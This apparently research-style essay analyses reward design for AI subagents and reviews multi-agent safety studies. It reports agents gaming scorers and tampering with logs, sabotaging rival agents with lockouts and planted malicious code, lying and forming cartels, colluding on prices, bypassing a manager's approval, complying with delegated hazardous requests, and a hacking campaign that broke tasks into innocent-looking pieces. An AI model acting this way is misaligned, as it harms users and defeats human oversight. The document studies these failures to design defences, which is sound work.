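Copied hacks are still less dangerous than what happened in July, when agents coordinated for days to trick the scorer and, as Greenblatt (2026) notes, tried to tamper with logs. A subagent that copies a configuration file doesn't plan like that, and the developer can stop the hack from spreading by fixing the tests or hiding the subagents' work from each other.

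So a role-bounded reward probably trades a rare, severe risk for more frequent, milder ones, as long as each subagent has limited permissions and a grader that can check its output. Without those conditions, the more frequent risks may also be severe. A subagent with access to a company's production servers could do serious damage alone, and hiding its work from the other subagents would keep them from noticing.

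## When subagents care only about their own task: conflict and unnoticed harm

A subagent can honestly satisfy an accurate local grader and still harm the rest of the system. It might damage another agent's work that is in its way, or notice a danger outside its assignment and ignore it. Unlike a role-bounded reward, a team reward gives it some reason to avoid both, at least when the final grader would detect the damage.

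Nobody seems to have trained subagents on role-bounded rewards and then measured this kind of harm. The closest experiments gave ordinary models narrow instructions, so they show how narrowly focused agents can behave, but not how often role-bounded training would produce the same behaviour.

### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the clearest case of conflict. In each run, the researchers started three copies of a Claude model on a shared machine and told each one to convert the same Python program to a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

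With every model tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions without asking anyone.

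A sensible orchestrator wouldn't give three subagents contradictory goals, so this experiment probably overstates how often subagents would fight. But subagents often need to change the same files, and Anthropic designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use. An agent can also retaliate against a person who blocks its task. In a review of agent failures in summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) cites an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

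Whether a role-bounded reward would encourage such sabotage depends on where the grader looks. If it checks which program is running on the shared machine at the end, an agent can raise its score by locking the others out. Suppose sabotage raises the agent's own score by g and lowers the team's by h. It then increases the agent's reward when

λ < g/(g + h)

With invented values of g = 0.2 and h = 0.3, a subagent gains from sabotage at any λ below 0.4. In the earlier patch example, a subagent gained from weakening the shared test at any λ above 1/6. If a developer faced both situations, no λ would discourage both behaviors, and any value between 1/6 and 0.4 would encourage both.

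A strictly role-bounded reward requires grading each agent's work on a separate copy of the system. This would remove the gain from sabotage, but it is hard to do for some jobs, such as keeping a live service running.

Some evidence suggests that training can make agents more ruthless. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic blamed this training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8's training. In a competition, however, one agent often gains by making another lose. A properly role-bounded reward removes that incentive.

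Agents can also harm each other without hostility. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and when they had no other way to coordinate, each sent requests more and more often to get its own jobs accepted. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Separate goals don't reliably prevent collusion either. In a pricing game where each agent maximised its own profit, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

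### Avoiding conflict by working apart

Anthropic also tested how well larger groups coordinate by giving groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. It recorded what fraction of their *pull requests* (proposed changes to the shared code) they merged. It also measured *code sharing*, which is high when agents mostly make small contributions to files that others wrote.

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial sharing. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

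Agents can avoid conflict by dividing up the work and leaving each other alone, which a role-bounded reward would encourage. The danger is that nobody checks for problems between the parts. The experiment doesn't show that working apart made the games worse, though, because all of them were bad, including Sonnet 5's.

A search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects gives some idea of what narrow assignments can miss. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents, free to choose where to look, found 266 flaws. Independent agents assigned to particular sections of code found 21 with about a quarter of the computing. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, and about half of the group's discoveries lay outside the core code where the independent agents were told to look. Within the core code, the two methods were about equally efficient, so the assigned agents were no worse at searching the code they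 covered.

### Reward, information and permission

Suppose a subagent is fixing a rounding error in the payments program while another subagent's module writes customers' card numbers to a public log. Whether the first subagent does anything about the log depends on three separate choices by the developer.

| Choice | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | An accurate rounding fix | A successful release |
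| What the subagent can see | One function | The whole program and the plan for it |
| What it may do | Finish its assignment | Refuse, report the leak, repair it or stop the release |

A subagent's reward, the information it sees, and its permissions can be set separately. A subagent with a role-bounded reward can see the whole program and have permission to stop the release, while one with a team reward might see only a single function and have no way to object. People often use "narrow" for limits on any of the three, which makes it easy to blame the reward for harm caused by missing information, or to assume that a subagent will report a problem because it is allowed to.

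### Harm that no single agent can see

A subagent that sees only a harmless-looking part of a task cannot object to the whole, whatever its reward and even if it is free to refuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a hacking group, known as GTG-1002, used Claude in a 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations. The attackers broke the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and withheld the context that would have revealed its purpose.

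*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) measured a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was operating a computer. Attacks succeeded 27.9% of the time when the model received the original instruction, and 79.1% of the time when it received the same task as a sequence of subtasks. The model could fail to recognise the task's purpose even when it had the full sequence, so a subagent that gets only one subtask has even less chance of recognising it.

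Sometimes the team has the necessary information but doesn't use it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. These agents were trying to make a good decision together, so a shared goal doesn't guarantee that important information reaches the others.

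### Teams that act less ethically than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks where a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. In ten of the tasks, the team was a simulated consultancy of managers, specialists and interns that wrote a proposal for a client, such as a plan to increase a bank's lending profits. In the other two, it was a software team that built a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat. The single agent ran on the same model as the team, which was Claude Opus 4.1 in the main comparison.

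AI graders scored the proposals for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on average. They also refused more often, and refusals received the top score, but the gap was still 2.27 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations, when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also preferred the single agents' proposals, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams did better on the business goals.

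How the teams divided the work seems to explain much of this. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs such as financial projections usually didn't. When an agent did object, others often ignored it and stopped including it in their emails. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation that set a goal of limiting misinformation, and a grader could have given that documentation full marks. But another agent wrote code that ranked likely misinformation higher. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent.

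This doesn't happen with every model. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consulting and hospital tasks, though it stayed the same in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. The comparison also kept the model fixed, so it measures the effect of working in a team rather than of any training reward.

A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), suggests that newer models still have the problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave the hospital task to a project manager and eight coders, whose program had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first target. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and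 discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient on average.

Teams sacrificed many more patients to save money than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a Mythos Preview team than for Mythos Preview alone, 36 points lower for Opus 4.7, and 35 points lower for Opus 4.6. The gap was only 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1, also a weaker model. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on another task, so a small gap on one task is weak evidence of a small gap on another.

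Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the combined program for harm. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. The researchers tried several remedies.

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis gap |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | Did not close it |
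| Every coder is responsible for safety and should fix any problem | Did not close it |
| Coders must report concerns to the project manager | Did not close it |
| The manager writes a safety document for everyone | Small and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder is in charge of safety and can edit any file | Worked on three models, uneven on two |
| Safety document and one coder in charge | Closed it reliably |

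The second row is the most informative. Every coder had permission and instructions to fix safety problems, but this wasn't enough. The successful teams made safety one agent's main job and told everyone clearly what safety required. This is encouraging for role-bounded rewards because it suggests a team can protect the whole system without making every subagent responsible for it. But all these remedies worked through instructions, so it's unclear whether they would still work after training had rewarded the other subagents only for their own parts.

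### Permission to refuse

A subagent might recognize that a request is harmful and be allowed to refuse, but still comply because another agent asked. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 hazardous requests to six models, first working alone and then in pairs, with one agent delegating to the other. Working alone, GPT-5 fully complied with 22% of the requests. As a subordinate to a more permissive model, it fully complied with 61%.

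There are two reasons to interpret these figures cautiously. Some of the extra compliance may have been harmless, because a subordinate counted as complying fully if it did everything the delegated instruction asked, and the first agent had sometimes removed the harmful part. The delegating agents were also under artificial pressure to finish the job.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite, fully complying with 20% of the requests when working alone but only 4% when working as a pair of agents. When Ying and colleagues gave the subordinate tools, it refused 65% of the tasks and never used a tool maliciously. So being a subordinate doesn't necessarily make a model obedient. Obedience probably depends on the model's training, and a local grader that scores only completed assignments would train the model not to refuse.

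### Agents that would each wait for a person

Another safeguard is to have agents ask a person before doing anything important. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people oversee it, correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible as a group.

In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign, scrap it or wait for a manager to decide. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them and earns 40% of the first campaign's profit plus 60% of the second's. The table shows what agent 1 expects the firm to earn.

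| Agent 1's choice | If agent 2 scraps its campaign | If agent 2 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Wait for the manager | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| Scrap | 0 | −0.48 |

If agent 2's campaign is scrapped, agent 1 prefers to wait. But if agent 2 launches, waiting lets the manager run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money, so agent 1 launches instead of waiting. Agent 2 has the same reason to launch, so both bypass the manager. This can't happen when total profit is just the sum of the two campaigns' separate profits, because the other agent's choice then changes the value of launching and the value of waiting by the same amount.

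Both agents want the firm to earn as much as possible and disagree only about how, so narrow loyalty doesn't cause this failure and a team reward wouldn't prevent it. A role-bounded reward would prevent it if the manager also judged each campaign separately, because neither an agent's reward nor its approval would then depend on the other agent. But if the manager still decided based on the firm's total profit, approval would be a poor guide to an agent's own score. With the same numbers, agent 1 would expect about 0.37 from waiting and 0.48 from launching.

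Narrow loyalty does matter in an example from an earlier version of the paper, where two rival countries' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Agrawal and colleagues chose payoffs in which both countries get 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system that expects its rival to act therefore does better by acting too. If it valued the two countries' total instead, it would gain nothing by acting, because the total would be 6 whether it acted or waited. Subagents working for one user should have less reason to race each other, unless their graders make them compete for something they share.

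### Rewarding subagents for reporting harm

A developer could keep the role-bounded reward and still train subagents to report harm outside their subtasks by having the local grader reward accurate warnings, regardless of what happens afterwards.

Suppose an accurate warning earns b points and a false alarm costs c. A subagent that thinks there is a probability p of real harm gains by reporting it when

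pb > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(b + c)

With b = 0.2 and c = 0.05, it should report anything it considers at least 20% likely. But if each of 100 subagents raises a false alarm on 2% of projects, independently of the others, 87% of projects will have at least one. People may then stop paying attention, so the developer has to set the penalty high enough to keep warnings useful.

The grader also has to check whether warnings are accurate. If it does this by examining the finished system, the subagent's reward again depends on other agents' work. A subagent might also create a problem just to report it. The developer can avoid both issues by planting known hazards in practice tasks before the subagents start, and rewarding only reports of those hazards. Subagents would then learn about the kinds of harm the developer thought to include, but might miss others.

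Rewarding a subagent for preventing harm, rather than for reporting it, would encourage unauthorised action whenever that improved the measure of harm. If the subagent's score rises only when the card numbers stay private, it gains by rewriting the other module, blocking the release or deleting the log that would reveal the leak. This is again a team reward, but it is based on one kind of outcome instead of overall success, so it wouldn't encourage weakening a test just to finish a project.

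Even a reward for reporting could teach a subagent to care about the outcome. To recognise a distant danger, it has to predict how the whole system will affect people, and a model that learns to do this may also come to want the danger gone. Some models, such as the Claude models in Malenfant's game, already seem to care in this way. This would make warnings more reliable, but a subagent that cares about the outcome might take further action if everyone ignores its warning.

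Researchers could test this by training subagents to report planted hazards, then giving them access to the other agents' files and ignoring their reports. If the subagents report the problem and leave the files alone, they have learned to report without taking over. The researchers should also check whether the same training makes subagents more willing to cheat for the team when no harm is involved. Neither test seems to exist yet.

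Warnings should go to the orchestrator and also to a person, or to an agent that gets no reward for finishing the project. The orchestrator learns from the team's result, so training could teach it to ignore warnings. If the final grader doesn't notice the leak, an orchestrator that delays the release to fix it will tend to score worse than one that ignores the warning.

That agent could be in charge of safety, as in the successful sepsis teams. Its reward can't be as narrow as the others', because its subtask is the safety of the whole system. Still, one agent with a broad responsibility is easier to watch than a hundred such agents. Srinivasan and colleagues let their safety agent edit every file, which would make it the most dangerous agent if its grader were flawed. A more cautious developer could let it stop a release but not change other agents' work, though nobody has shown that this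 would protect the patients equally well.
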